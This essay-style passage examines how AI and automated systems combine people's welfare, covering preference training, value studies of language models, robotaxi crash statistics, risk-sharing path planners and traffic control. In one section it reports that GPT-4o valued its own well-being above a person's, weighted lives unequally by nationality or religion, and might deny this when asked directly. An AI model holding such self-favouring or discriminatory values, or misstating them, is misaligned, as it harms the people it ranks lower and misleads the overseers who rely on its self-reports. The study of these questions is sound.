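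Suppose 60% of users prefer answer A and would gain 1 unit of well-being from getting it instead of B. The other 40% prefer B and would gain 5. Among 100 people, A produces gains of 60 and B produces gains of 200, so total well-being is higher with B. If each user picks the answer they prefer, A gets 60% of the votes, and its fitted score is higher than B's by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or 0.41. The votes don't record that each person in the minority would gain five times as much.

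Real raters are less consistent, which helps a little. In the standard statistical model, someone who gains 1 from A picks it only 73% of the time, while someone who gains 5 from B picks B more than 99% of the time. A then gets 44% of the votes and B wins, because people with a weak preference vote against it more often than people with a strong one.

That rescue is fragile. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) considers a 70% majority with the same mild preference. A now gets at least 51% of the votes, however much the minority loses. The paper also shows that, under simplifying assumptions about the data, the standard method recovers a weighted average of people's preferences rather than the plain average. Each person's weight equals the variance of their choices. Somebody whose choices are close to 50–50 gets almost the maximum weight of 0.25, while somebody who picks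 one side 99% of the time gets about 0.01. A stronger preference therefore adds less and less to a person's influence.

### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues propose an alternative, the sign estimator, which uses the same pooled votes but penalises mistakes differently. Under the standard method, a vote that goes against the scores by 3 points adds a penalty of 3.05 and one that goes against them by 0.1 adds 0.74, so a few badly wrong predictions can shift the whole ranking. The sign estimator counts each as one mistake and looks for the ranking that the fewest votes go against. A pair with a large majority therefore counts for more than a close one, but the size of the gap between two scores makes no difference.

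The method assumes that people's preferences are symmetric around the average. For everyone who likes an answer 3 points more than average, someone else must like it 3 points less. The average and median preferences are then the same, so for each pair of answers, the majority prefers the one with the higher average utility. The standard method can still get the ranking wrong under this assumption, because it fits a single set of scores to all the percentages.

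If symmetry holds and there is enough data, the sign estimator is guaranteed to rank answers by average utility. When utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features, the error shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving the error takes eight times as many comparisons. Finding the exact best fit is computationally hard, so the researchers use a smooth approximation.

They tested it on 43,834 pairs of answers from a data set Anthropic had collected for training. GPT-4o-mini simulated the raters as 200 "digital twins", each based on one person's answers to about 500 survey questions. With 200,000 comparisons, the angle between the estimated and true average preferences fell from 63° under the standard method to 41° under theirs, and the share of pairs ranked wrongly fell from 12% to 8%. Tracking who made each choice and sorting people into two groups also improved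 on the standard method, but by less.

These simulated preferences aren't symmetric, so the method seems to tolerate some violation of its assumption. However, two personas differed by only about 10 percentage points on an average pair, and 200 personas played by one language model may disagree less than 200 real people would. The 60/40 example is far from symmetric. If people there pick the answer they prefer, the sign estimator also chooses A. It corrects an error in how the standard method fits many comparisons at once, but it can't detect strong minority preferences that the votes didn't record.

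### Impact space and a floor for everyone

A developer who records who made each choice can estimate each person's preferences separately and then decide openly how to combine them. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows how to combine the estimates. It assumes that a person's utility is a weighted sum of an option's features, such as an answer's length or formality, and that the developer knows roughly which questions the system will face.

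For each question $z$, let $a_z$ be the list of differences between the two options' features. Let $t_z$ be the system's probability of choosing the first option, minus one half. The system's impact is the average over questions,

$$\psi = \mathbb{E}[\,t_z\, a_z\,],$$

which measures how much more of each feature it delivers than a coin flip would. If $\theta_n$ is the list of weights that person $n$ puts on the features, then that person's gain over a coin flip is $\theta_n \cdot \psi$. Everyone's welfare is a linear function of $\psi$, and the possible impacts form a convex shape with flat sides. A developer can therefore find the highest total with standard linear programming, and can add conditions such as a minimum for each person.

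Here are several policies for the 60/40 example, measured against a coin flip between the two answers:

| Chance of giving A | Each person in the 60% | Each person in the 40% | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | +0.5 | −2.5 | −0.70 |
| 60% | +0.1 | −0.5 | −0.14 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | −0.25 | +1.25 | +0.35 |
| 0% | −0.5 | +2.5 | +0.70 |

Ordinary preference training leads to the 60% row. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that fitting a model to pooled comparisons has the same effect, on average, as answering each question by picking a rater at random and copying their choice. In this example, the result is worse than a coin flip. If developers then train the model to maximize its score, the result gets even worse, moving towards the 100% row.

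The sum is highest if the system never gives A. If the developer requires that nobody loses more than 0.25, the best policy gives A a quarter of the time. If nobody may lose anything, the only permitted policy is the coin flip. With many questions, a strict floor lowers the sum by less, because the system can make up for a person's losses on one question with gains on another. The maximin rule sets a common floor as high as possible.

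A floor is a kind of priority weighting, because the best policy under a set of floors also maximises an ordinary weighted sum that gives extra weight only to people who would otherwise fall below their floors. The developer picks the floor, and the weights follow from the calculation. A floor is easier to explain to the people affected than a value of $\alpha$.

Maximising a sum also gives people a reason to exaggerate. If the 60% claimed to gain 10 from A, they would get it every time. Copying a randomly drawn person on each question removes this incentive, because people can't gain by overstating how much they care. In theory the cost to total welfare has no limit. The researchers measured it on choices that people had made about four subjects:

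| Choices about | Total welfare lost by copying a random person |
|---|---|
| Who should get a kidney | 15.7% |
| Answers from language models | 26.0% |
| Where to send donated food | 31.0% |
| Whom a self-driving car should spare | 41.8% |

The loss was smallest for kidneys, where people mostly agreed on which features count in a patient's favour and disagreed about how much.

The language-model data came from 2,387 people. Maximising the sum left some of them worse off than a coin flip would have, as did ordinary training and random copying. Floors necessarily removed the worst losses, but most of the resulting loss to everyone else came from meeting the floor for a small number of people. A developer could look at who those people are before deciding whether to lower the floor.

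All of this protects people only to the extent that the model captures their preferences. The fitted preferences predicted 88% of people's other choices about kidneys and 75% of their choices between language-model answers, but only 60% of their choices about self-driving cars, where guessing would get 50%. A floor based on the self-driving car preferences therefore offers little protection to an actual person. The assumption about weighted sums matters less, since allowing for curved preferences changed total welfare by 1% to 4%.

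Both methods also estimate how strongly people feel from how consistently they choose, so a careful rater with mild preferences can count for more than a distracted rater with strong ones.

### Asking instead of guessing

An assistant can sometimes avoid the conflict by asking what its user wants. *When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) studies when this is worth the user's time. In its model, users fall into two groups with opposite tastes, though each user differs from their group on some details. The assistant knows how common each taste is but not which group the user belongs to. Each question is as bad for the user as one wrong detail.

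Suppose a task has ten details, 80% of users belong to the larger group, and users differ from their group's taste on a tenth of the details. An assistant that asks no questions will guess the larger group's taste every time.

| | Larger group | Smaller group | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 9.00 | 1.00 | 7.40 |
| One question | 7.38 | 7.38 | 7.38 |

Asking one question lowers the mean by 0.02 and raises the smaller group's score from 1 to 7.38. The sum is slightly higher if the assistant asks nothing, but with even slight priority weighting, asking is better. Park and colleagues find more generally that the best number of questions depends on how averse the planner is to inequality. An assistant trained to maximise average satisfaction may therefore ask too few questions and leave users with unusual tastes worse off.

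### What people chose for an AI assistant

Weidinger and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, asked people how an AI assistant should share out its help. In five studies, 2,508 participants played a game in which group members gathered wood, some from much better land than others. Participants chose between an assistant that would add the most to the group's total and one that would help the worst-off member.

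Participants who didn't know whether their own land would be good or bad chose to help the worst-off more often than those who did know. They also appealed to fairness more often when explaining their choice, and were more likely to stick with it after learning their position. Harsanyi's impartial observer, who is equally ignorant of her position, maximises the mean instead. The participants' attitudes to risk didn't adequately explain their preference for helping the worst-off. But they had only two principles to choose from, so we can't tell from the study how much priority they would give the worst-off, or whether they would accept the maximin rule when others would lose a lot.

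A year earlier, Bakker and colleagues (2022) had built the choice of rule into a language model in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*. Members of small groups wrote their opinions on questions such as whether to raise taxes on the rich. The system drafted several consensus statements, predicted how much each member would agree with each, and used a welfare function to combine the predictions. This function could range from the sum through the product to the minimum. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of an ordinary prompted model more than 70% of the time. Members whose opinions the researchers secretly left out were more likely to disagree with the result.

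Later work moved away from welfare functions. Tessler and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, predicted how each member would rank the drafts and picked the winner with a voting rule. Participants preferred the resulting statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Voting on rankings avoids comparing how strongly different people feel. It also brings back the 60/40 problem, because a ranking doesn't record how strongly a member prefers one draft to another.

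### How language models share things out

Researchers have also tested what language models do when left to choose a rule themselves. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, had each of 20 models assign maths and general-knowledge questions, one at a time, to 12 smaller language models of very different ability. There were 63 rounds of 50 questions each, and the researchers counted each question as a benefit to the model that received it.

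They measured efficiency as correct answers per unit of computing cost, and inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone gets the same amount and close to 1 if one recipient gets nearly everything. A model's score was its efficiency multiplied by one minus the Gini coefficient. The same formula, with the total in place of efficiency, gives the more equal plan a higher score for the three people at the start of this section. The Gini coefficient of 9, 9, 0 is one third, so that plan scores 18 × 2/3 = 12, while 5, 5, 5 scores 15.

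| Allocator | Equality (1 − Gini) | Efficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324, the best model | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| GPT-5-High, the worst model | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| Whoever has had the fewest questions | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| Whoever has been most efficient | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that most models have a strong utilitarian orientation, sacrificing equality for efficiency. But their own baselines suggest a simpler explanation, that the models are poor allocators. A model trying to maximise efficiency could have copied the rule in the last row and scored 122, but no model scored above 70. All 20 models allocated less equally than random choice, and 15 of them also had lower overall scores. One likely reason for the poor allocation, the researchers found, is that several of the weaker models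 kept relying on initial ability ratings after seeing the recipients' actual performance.

The word "utilitarian" is also used loosely here, because efficiency measures what the recipients produce, not how well off they are. Utilitarians add up benefits to people, and in this game the benefit is getting work.

The models' choices changed readily with the prompt. Threatening a penalty for inequality raised the equality measure by an average of 0.08 across ten models and lowered efficiency by 6.26. For Claude Sonnet 4, the threat raised equality by 0.23. Arguing that fairness is valuable in itself had a much smaller effect of 0.02. Limiting DeepSeek-V3 to one sentence of reasoning lowered its equality measure from 0.59 to 0.45.

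In *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025) tested models on principles instead of allocations. They asked 15 models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, to rate their agreement with statements from a psychological questionnaire from 1 to 7. Some statements concern impartial beneficence, such as the claim that it is wrong to keep money one doesn't need when it could do others a lot of good. Others concern instrumental harm, such as the claim that innocent people must sometimes die if this saves more lives overall. A strict believer in maximising the sum of well-being should agree with both kinds of statement.

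The models mostly rejected instrumental harm. The public had averaged 3.31, and nine of the 11 models that answered consistently scored significantly lower, with Gemini 1.5 Pro lowest at 1.53. On impartial beneficence, ten of 14 models, mainly smaller ones, scored significantly above the public's 3.65. GPT-4 scored 3.64, and Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro were both below the public. Models with these attitudes would be reluctant to carry out a plan that harms one person to help several others, whether they were told to maximise total or average well-being.

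A first test showed that wording significantly affected the answers, so the researchers used six versions of each question, some with the scale reversed, and averaged the results. But a model that answers 6 to everything scores 6 on the normal scale and 2 on the reversed one, and its average of 4 looks like a neutral opinion. To catch such cases, the researchers discarded five of the 30 results for varying too much, but they chose the cut-off by eye. A set of 90 new statements gave similar results for the nine models they tried it on. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the scores are poor evidence about current systems.

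### Exchange rates between lives

Both the sum and the mean count everyone's well-being equally, wherever they live. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, report that GPT-4o's choices don't. They repeatedly gave models two outcomes and asked which "implied state of the world" the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. From the choices they estimated a utility for each outcome. For outcomes in which $N$ people of some kind survive or benefit, they fitted

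$$U(N) = a \ln N + b,$$

with separate values of $a$ and $b$ for each kind of person. The exchange rate between two groups is the ratio of numbers at which the utilities are equal.

By this method, GPT-4o's preferences equated one Japanese life with about ten American lives, and one atheist's life with about ten Christian lives. They also ranked its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. When asked directly, the model may deny preferring one country's people to another's.

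The curve departs from the total rule even within a single country. Under that rule, saving twice as many people is worth twice as much, so the graph would be a straight line. On a logarithmic curve, going from 10 lives to 20 adds as much value as going from 1,000 to 2,000. If a model applied this curve to gambles, it would be indifferent between saving 100 people for certain and a coin flip between saving 10 and saving 1,000, although the coin flip saves 505 on average. The curve might also reflect how clearly the model distinguishes large numbers rather than how much it values them.

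Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the utilities depended on how the questions were presented. They translated the questions into six other languages, altered the punctuation and phrasing, relabelled the options and placed the questions inside software logs. GPT-4o's utilities stayed highly correlated across these versions. But exchange rates can change a lot even when the correlation across a wide range of outcomes is high. The utilities run from about −3 to 3, and the exchange rate grows exponentially with the gap between two groups. If $a$ is 0.5 for both groups, a gap of 1.15 gives an exchange rate of 10 to 1, and a gap of 0.35 gives 2 to 1. Moving from one gap to the other would hardly affect the overall correlation.

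Critics have also questioned how the models interpreted the choice. The prompt describes the options as observations about the world, so a model might be judging which piece of news is better without assuming that the people in the other option die. When one critic reran the test with a reworded question, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini showed much weaker preferences between nationalities and religions. A forced choice also prevents a model from answering that two lives are equally valuable. In other tests of models' values, adding or removing a neutral option greatly changed the results.

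One of the paper's co-authors later reported that letting models reason before they answer brings the exchange rates much closer to 1. The original figures therefore describe snap judgements, and are more relevant to systems that score thousands of cases with one-word answers than to systems that reason through each decision. In a later rerun of the snap-judgement test on newer models, only Grok 4 Fast valued people roughly equally across race and sex. Researchers have since extended the method to 2026 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, and now score each country under several wordings of the question.

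## Setting the target in transport

Suppose self-driving cars cut a city's crashes from 2 to 1 per million miles. Rides also get cheaper, so the distance driven rises from 100 million to 250 million miles a year. The number of crashes then rises from 200 to 250 a year, even though the crash rate has halved.

If the city's population stays at one million, crashes per 1,000 residents rise from 0.20 to 0.25, in proportion to total crashes. Crashes per mile fall because the number of miles driven grows faster than the number of crashes.

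### Crashes per mile or crashes in total

The number of crashes per mile is the right figure for someone whose decision won't affect the distance travelled. An engineer comparing two versions of the driving software on the same routes needs this rate, and so does a passenger choosing a taxi for a trip she will make anyway. A hospital planning its emergency department needs the total number of crashes.

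Neither crashes per mile nor total crashes is a good objective for a system that also sets fares or sends cars around the city. If it minimises crashes per mile, it can lower the rate by sending empty cars round a quiet ring road. If it minimises total crashes, it can lower the total by raising fares until people stay at home.

The obvious remedy is to count the value of the extra travel. Suppose one crash destroys as much well-being as $v$ million miles of extra travel create. Compared with the old situation, the city gains 150 million miles and suffers 50 more crashes, so it is better off if $v$ is below 3. But it may also be able to adopt self-driving cars and hold travel at 100 million miles with a road charge, which would leave only 100 crashes. Compared with that option, the extra 150 million miles cause 150 more crashes and are worth having only if $v$ is below 1. If $v$ is 2, self-driving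 cars with unlimited travel are better than the old situation, but adding a road charge is better still, and a review that compares only "before" and "after" would leave that option out.

Estimates of $v$ based on ordinary trips will often be too low. Cheap fares add many trips that people didn't think worth making at the old price, and these create less well-being per mile. Also, some of the people hurt in the extra crashes will be pedestrians who got nothing out of the trip.

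### What the driverless-car figures measure

Most of the public data on driverless cars come from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. On 24 September 2026, it published figures for more than 270 million miles driven without a human driver in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco, up to the end of June. Waymo estimates that its cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82%. It estimates a 95% reduction in crashes causing serious injury or worse. The estimated reduction in injury crashes was 93% for those involving pedestrians, 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists.

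The first two numbers imply about 1,026 expected injury crashes (3.8 per million miles) and 185 actual ones (0.7 per million miles). The comparison counts crashes regardless of who caused them.

These are the company's own figures, but other evidence is consistent with them. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, cites an analysis by Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers. The analysis found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in the same areas and years. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison over 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88% fewer insurance claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury. Compared with recent cars with driver-assistance features, the reductions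 were 86% and 90%. According to Quartz (2026), Waymo's research includes work with the reinsurer Swiss Re and has passed peer review.

The evidence is strong for ordinary injury crashes but much weaker for the worst ones. In figures through March 2026, Waymo reported 47 fewer serious-injury crashes than expected, a reduction of 94%. That implies about 50 expected crashes and three actual ones, so two more would have brought the reduction down to 90%. Deaths are even rarer. US traffic kills a little over one person per 100 million miles, which implies only about three expected deaths in 270 million miles.

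Quartz notes that the cars use only pre-mapped urban roads, and Waymo's human benchmarks are for surface streets. So the results don't show how the same cars would do on a country road in snow.

Empty cars also affect the injury figures. In Jang's sample of more serious driverless crashes, 52% of the cars had no passenger. Someone was hurt in 28% of all the driverless crashes in the sample, compared with 66% of comparable human crashes. When the driverless car had a passenger, the figure was 44%. Jang calculates that empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Whether this matters depends on the question. An empty car does injure fewer people, but a passenger deciding whether to get in wants to know the risk in an occupied car.

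If Waymo's cars were empty for half their miles and all their injury crashes happened in the other half, they would have had 1.4 injury crashes per million occupied miles, still 64% below the human benchmark of 3.8. The second assumption is harsher than the truth, since empty cars can injure people outside them.

Other companies are harder to assess because few publish their mileage. Jang's method doesn't need mileage because it compares the kinds of crash that driverless and human-driven cars have. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes while turning across oncoming traffic make up a much smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human-driven ones. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the vehicle in front. These comparisons don't measure how often driverless cars crash, since the shares would stay the same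 if every kind of crash doubled.

Dividing by a mismatched denominator can be worse than not dividing at all. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), reported incidents with autonomous vehicles rise slightly over time while incidents per million miles fall. This would be a real example of the pattern in the invented city, but neither trend is statistically distinguishable from zero. The mileage also covers only California, while the incidents come from several jurisdictions.

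### Whether people travel more

Waymo's estimate of 841 avoided crashes assumes that human drivers would otherwise have covered the same distance. This is a fair way to compare drivers, but it doesn't measure how many crashes the service prevented in a city, because some passengers would have taken a bus or stayed at home, and human drivers would not have made some of the empty trips.

If Waymo's benchmark is right, the effect on total injury crashes depends on how many of its miles replaced human driving:

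| Share of miles that replaced human driving | Human crashes avoided | Waymo crashes | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,026 | 185 | −841 |
| 50% | 513 | 185 | −328 |
| 18% | 185 | 185 | 0 |
| 10% | 103 | 185 | +82 |

The total number of crashes falls as long as more than 18% of the miles replaced human driving. If the crash rate falls by a fraction $r$, travel can grow by a factor of $1/(1-r)$ before the total rises. In the invented city that factor is 2, but travel grew by a factor of 2.5, so the total rose. With Waymo's 82% reduction, the factor is about 5.6. Travel would have to grow that much to cancel the safety gain, though a smaller increase could still add congestion and pollution.

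There is little direct evidence on how much people would travel if they had self-driving cars. In *Projecting Travelers into a World of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2018), Harb, Xiao and colleagues gave 13 people in the San Francisco Bay Area a free chauffeur for a week, to simulate owning a self-driving car. Participants could also send the chauffeur on errands without them. Distance travelled by car rose 83%. This probably overstates the lasting effect, since the chauffeur was free and people may have used the service more because they had it for only a week. The result is also a poor guide to robotaxis, which charge for every trip.

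Even an accurate figure for extra travel wouldn't show whether the travel was worthwhile. Waymo's announcements include praise from organisations for blind people and people with epilepsy, some of whom can't drive. New trips by people who can't drive could be worth far more per mile than the average trip. Other trips replace a parent's drive. If a teenager takes a robotaxi home from a concert, she adds robotaxi miles, but her parents don't have to drive there and back.

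### What the rules require

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 covers both the rate and, arguably, the total. It requires the government to write safety principles with two aims. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and road safety in Great Britain should be better with these vehicles than without them. The cars in the invented city could meet the first aim, but meeting the second would depend on whether "road safety" means crashes per mile or the total number of crashes.

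The first test is also stricter than a comparison with average drivers, because the average includes drunk and exhausted drivers. Waymo uses the average human crash rate as its benchmark. If careful drivers had half as many injury crashes per mile as average drivers, Waymo's 82% reduction would shrink to 64% when measured against them.

Germany's ethics commission on automated driving concluded in 2017 that licensing such systems is justifiable only if they are expected to cause less harm than human driving, which it called a positive balance of risks. Its guidelines allow general programming to reduce the number of injuries, but forbid ranking potential victims by age, sex or other personal features, or offsetting one victim against another, even if doing so would lower total harm. A 2021 German law bans weighting lives by personal characteristics when a risk to someone's life is unavoidable.

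The EU's 2022 regulation on approving fully automated vehicles contains the same ban. It also suggests a limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. In that time, a vehicle averaging 50 miles per hour covers 500 million miles and one averaging 25 covers 250 million, so the limit allows the slower vehicle twice as many deaths per mile. Measuring by the hour makes sense if the concern is how much risk passengers face while on board, but miles or trips would be a better measure for passengers who need to get across town.

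### How a planner spreads risk

A self-driving car can have a low crash rate and still protect its own passengers by endangering cyclists. To prevent this, the software that chooses the car's path has to account for how risk is distributed among road users. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner that does this, and its code is public.

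Many times during a drive, the planner generates a set of possible paths and predicts where other road users will go. For each path and each person, it multiplies the probability of a collision by the expected harm, on a scale from 0 to 1, to get a risk. The estimate of harm depends largely on how abruptly the collision changes a person's speed:

$$\Delta v_1 = u \times \frac{m_2}{m_1 + m_2},$$

where $m_1$ is the mass of the person and their vehicle, $m_2$ is the mass of whatever they collide with, and $u$ is the speed of one relative to the other just before impact. If a 1,500 kg car hits a stationary cyclist who weighs 100 kg with her bicycle at 10 metres per second, her speed changes by 9.4 metres per second and the car's by 0.6. The formula therefore already shows why the same crash is so much worse for her. The model also treats people outside vehicles separately, and it ignores age,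 sex and damage to property.

Any path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk is off limits unless every path does. Overtaking a cyclist might break the limit, for instance, in which case the car stays behind her. The planner then gives each remaining path a cost for risk, delay and discomfort, and picks the cheapest. The risk cost is

$$J = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M - w_B J_R,$$

where the $w$'s are adjustable weights. With $n$ road users, $R_i$ for the risk to person $i$ and $H_i$ for the harm if a collision happens, the terms are:

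| Term | Formula | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Overall risk, $J_B$ | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i R_i$ | More risk to anyone |
| Inequality, $J_E$ | Mean of $\lvert R_i - R_j\rvert$ over all pairs | Bigger differences in risk |
| Worst harm, $J_M$ | $(\max_i H_i)^{\gamma}$, with $\gamma \geq 1$ | A worse possible injury, however unlikely |
| Responsibility, $J_R$ | $\sum_i r_i R_i$ | More risk to people who helped create it |

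Geisslinger and colleagues describe the first term as minimising overall risk, but it is a mean across road users. Every path at a given moment involves the same road users, so minimising this term alone would select the same path whether it was a mean or a sum. The selected path can differ once the planner weighs risk against delay, because it doesn't divide the penalty for delay by the number of people nearby.

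Suppose that driving faster saves time worth 0.002 and raises one pedestrian's risk by 0.01. If the scene contains two road users, the mean risk rises by 0.005 and the car slows down. If it contains twenty, and the other nineteen are unaffected, the mean rises by 0.0005 and the car speeds up. Adding the inequality term at equal weight raises the penalty to only 0.0015, so the car still speeds up. The pedestrian faces the same added risk in both scenes, and a sum would count it equally in both. The worst-harm term and the risk limit don't shrink as the number of road users grows, so they give her some protection.

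The inequality term causes a different problem, which Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Welfarist Control Design*: common measures of inequality can favour an outcome that is worse for everybody. If two people suffer harms of 1 and 2 under one option and 3 each under another, the second option is more equal. Combining inequality with the mean avoids this only if the weight on inequality is small enough. If a passenger's risk is 1 and a cyclist's is 7, in any small unit, the mean is 4 and the difference is 6, so with equal weights the first two terms add up to 10. Raising the passenger's risk to 3 without helping the cyclist changes the sum to 5 + 4 = 9, which counts as an improvement because lower scores are better.

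With $n$ people, each unit of extra risk to the safest person changes the sum of these two terms by $(w_B - 2w_E)/n$. The weight on inequality must therefore be no more than half the weight on overall risk, or the extra risk will lower the sum. Geisslinger and colleagues used equal weights in their tests, so these two terms don't prevent pointless risks, though their other cost terms may do so in practice.

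The responsibility term gives less weight to the risk of people who cause danger, for example by breaking traffic rules or driving a heavy vehicle. It isn't meant to make the car try to increase their risk, but the formula as printed doesn't prevent this, because it divides the overall risk by $n$ but not the deduction for responsibility. With four road users, the risk to a person with a responsibility of 0.5 adds a quarter of its size to the cost and subtracts half, so endangering that person lowers the cost. Dividing both terms by $n$ would fix this.

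Geisslinger and colleagues used 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios to compare their ethical planner with a "selfish" planner that counted only the car's own risk and a standard planner that ignored risk. They compared the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. The ethical and selfish planners both lowered risk for everyone compared with the standard one. The ethical planner kept the car's own risk close to that of the selfish planner and greatly reduced the risk to pedestrians and cyclists, who still faced more danger than people in cars.

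In simulated crashes, pedestrians and cyclists suffered about the same harm under the ethical and selfish planners, which the researchers attributed partly to the small number of crashes. The simulated road users didn't react to the car, so the researchers left out the responsibility term. The experiment shows that a planner can shift risk away from vulnerable people while making its passengers only slightly worse off, but it doesn't yet show that fewer vulnerable people would be hurt.

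### Crash dilemmas

Public debate has concentrated on a rarer problem, a car that can't avoid killing somebody and has to choose whom. In *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan found that people approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more people, but preferred to ride in cars that always protected their passengers. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad and colleagues, 2018) collected about 40 million online choices in such dilemmas. People tended to spare the larger group and the young, though choices differed between countries.

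The usual objection is that such choices hardly ever arise. A real car can make only uncertain predictions about how many people would die if it swerved or braked, and it can usually slow down well before the only options left are fatal. A European Commission expert group therefore treats dilemmas as a limiting case of risk management. German and EU law also rules out acting on the preference for sparing the young.

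The 2016 result matters more for everyday driving. Geisslinger and colleagues suggest that users might choose some of the planner's weights. If buyers want cars that put them first, many would presumably lower the weight on other people's risk, and a cyclist beside them would have no say in that choice.

### Traffic lights and spare buses

Traffic lights distribute waiting time in much the same way. Suppose two cars are waiting on a side street. Turning the main road's light red would delay 20 cars by 15 seconds each, or 300 seconds in total. Leaving it green would keep the two cars waiting another two minutes each, or 240 seconds in total. The same 22 cars are there either way, so both total and average delay are lower if the two cars wait.

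The controller makes the same choice whether the people waiting have just arrived or have been there for ten minutes, because the time they have already lost is the same under both options. If the main road is still busy two minutes later, the controller will make them wait again.

*FairSCOSCA* (Riehl, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) proposes two changes to the traffic-signal systems SCOOT and SCATS, which together control more than 60,000 junctions worldwide. These systems give more green time to the approach that makes the fullest use of it, usually the main road. The first change subtracts a penalty for waiting time on the other approaches. This penalty can stop the main road from gaining green time but can't reduce what it already has. The second change lets a car that has just missed a green light borrow a few seconds from the opposing traffic, which gets them back in the next cycle.

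The researchers simulated both changes on an afternoon at five junctions in Esslingen, Germany, with 20 runs for each controller:

| Delay in seconds | Standard | Waiting penalty | Borrowed green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 127 | 114 | 129 |
| Longest | 878 | 852 | 808 |
| Median, from main road | 115 | 98 | 115 |
| Median, from side roads | 138 | 129 | 140 |

On these numbers, the waiting penalty helped drivers from both kinds of road, but those from the main road more. The gap between them widened from 22 to 31 seconds, although the paper claims less discrimination against side roads. In a separate breakdown in the paper, average delays rise for both groups and the gap narrows. Both averages in that breakdown are also higher than the overall average in the table, which can't be right if every vehicle belongs to one of the two groups. Penalizing waiting is a sensible idea, but it needs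 a cleaner test.

Minimising total delay can also leave open who should wait. Shilov, Elokda and colleagues (2025), in *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control*, consider 40 long-distance and 40 short-distance commuters who share a last stretch of road with a fast and a slow route. Minimising the sum determines how many people use each route but not which people. Adding weight for the worst-off gives the long-distance commuters a stronger claim to the fast route, to make up for their earlier delay. The product rule, with no traffic control as its baseline, has everyone use each route half the time.

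Hall and colleagues' transport example is about buses. A city has six buses, a suburb has three, and the operator has four spares. Each bus takes an hour to complete its route, so the average wait is 30 minutes divided by the number of buses. If the city has 1,000 travellers and the suburb has 100 (invented figures), the options are:

| Spares to city / suburb | City wait (min) | Suburb wait (min) | Minutes saved, city | Minutes saved, suburb | Total saved |
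|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 / 0 | 3.0 | 10.0 | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| 3 / 1 | 3.3 | 7.5 | 1,667 | 250 | 1,917 |
| 2 / 2 | 3.8 | 6.0 | 1,250 | 400 | 1,650 |
| 1 / 3 | 4.3 | 5.0 | 714 | 500 | 1,214 |
| 0 / 4 | 5.0 | 4.3 | 0 | 571 | 571 |

The total saving in waiting time is highest when all four spare buses go to the city. The product of the two areas' savings is highest when each gets two, and the smaller of the two savings, which maximin maximizes, is highest when three go to the suburb. Moving one bus from the city to the suburb reduces the total saving by 4% and cuts the suburb's wait by a quarter, so even a mild priority for the suburb could justify it.

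Hall and colleagues also ask whether to be fair every day or over time. In one of their examples, two people have to do a task twice. Whoever does it alone bears a burden of 10, while sharing it means a burden of 8 each. Applying maximin to each occasion separately means they share both times, for a total of 16 each. Applying it to the two occasions together means they take turns, which leaves both better off, with a total of 10 each.

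A controller can only make groups take turns if it records who lost out last time. In simulations of the bus example, policies that balanced only the expected outcomes left a large gap between city and suburb in a week when city demand was unusually high. A policy that tracked what each area had actually received kept the gap much smaller. A traffic light could similarly keep a running total of delays on each approach.

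A controller that plans to make up for a delay later may never do so if it keeps revising its plan. Hall and colleagues found that an energy controller using maximin planned to give one household no grid electricity at first and compensate it afterwards. Such controllers carry out only the first step of each plan before planning again, so the household might never be compensated. A traffic light could likewise keep a side street waiting by always planning to serve it in the next cycle.

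## Setting the target in healthcare

A health service with a fixed budget often has to choose between small gains for many patients and large gains for a few. Health economists compare these gains using the quality-adjusted life year (QALY). A year in full health is worth 1 and being dead is worth 0. A year in poor health falls in between, or below 0 if people consider the condition worse than death.

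If $q_t$ is the quality of a patient's health in year $t$ with a treatment and $q_t^0$ is the quality without it, then

$$\text{QALYs gained} = \sum_t \left(q_t - q_t^0\right).$$

Suppose a drug raises a patient's health from 0.6 to 0.8 for the five years she would have lived anyway, and then gives her two more years at 0.8. She gains 5 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.6 QALYs.

The quality weights usually come from asking members of the public about trade-offs. If people think ten years with a condition are as good as eight years in full health, the condition gets a weight of 0.8.

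### One budget, two treatments

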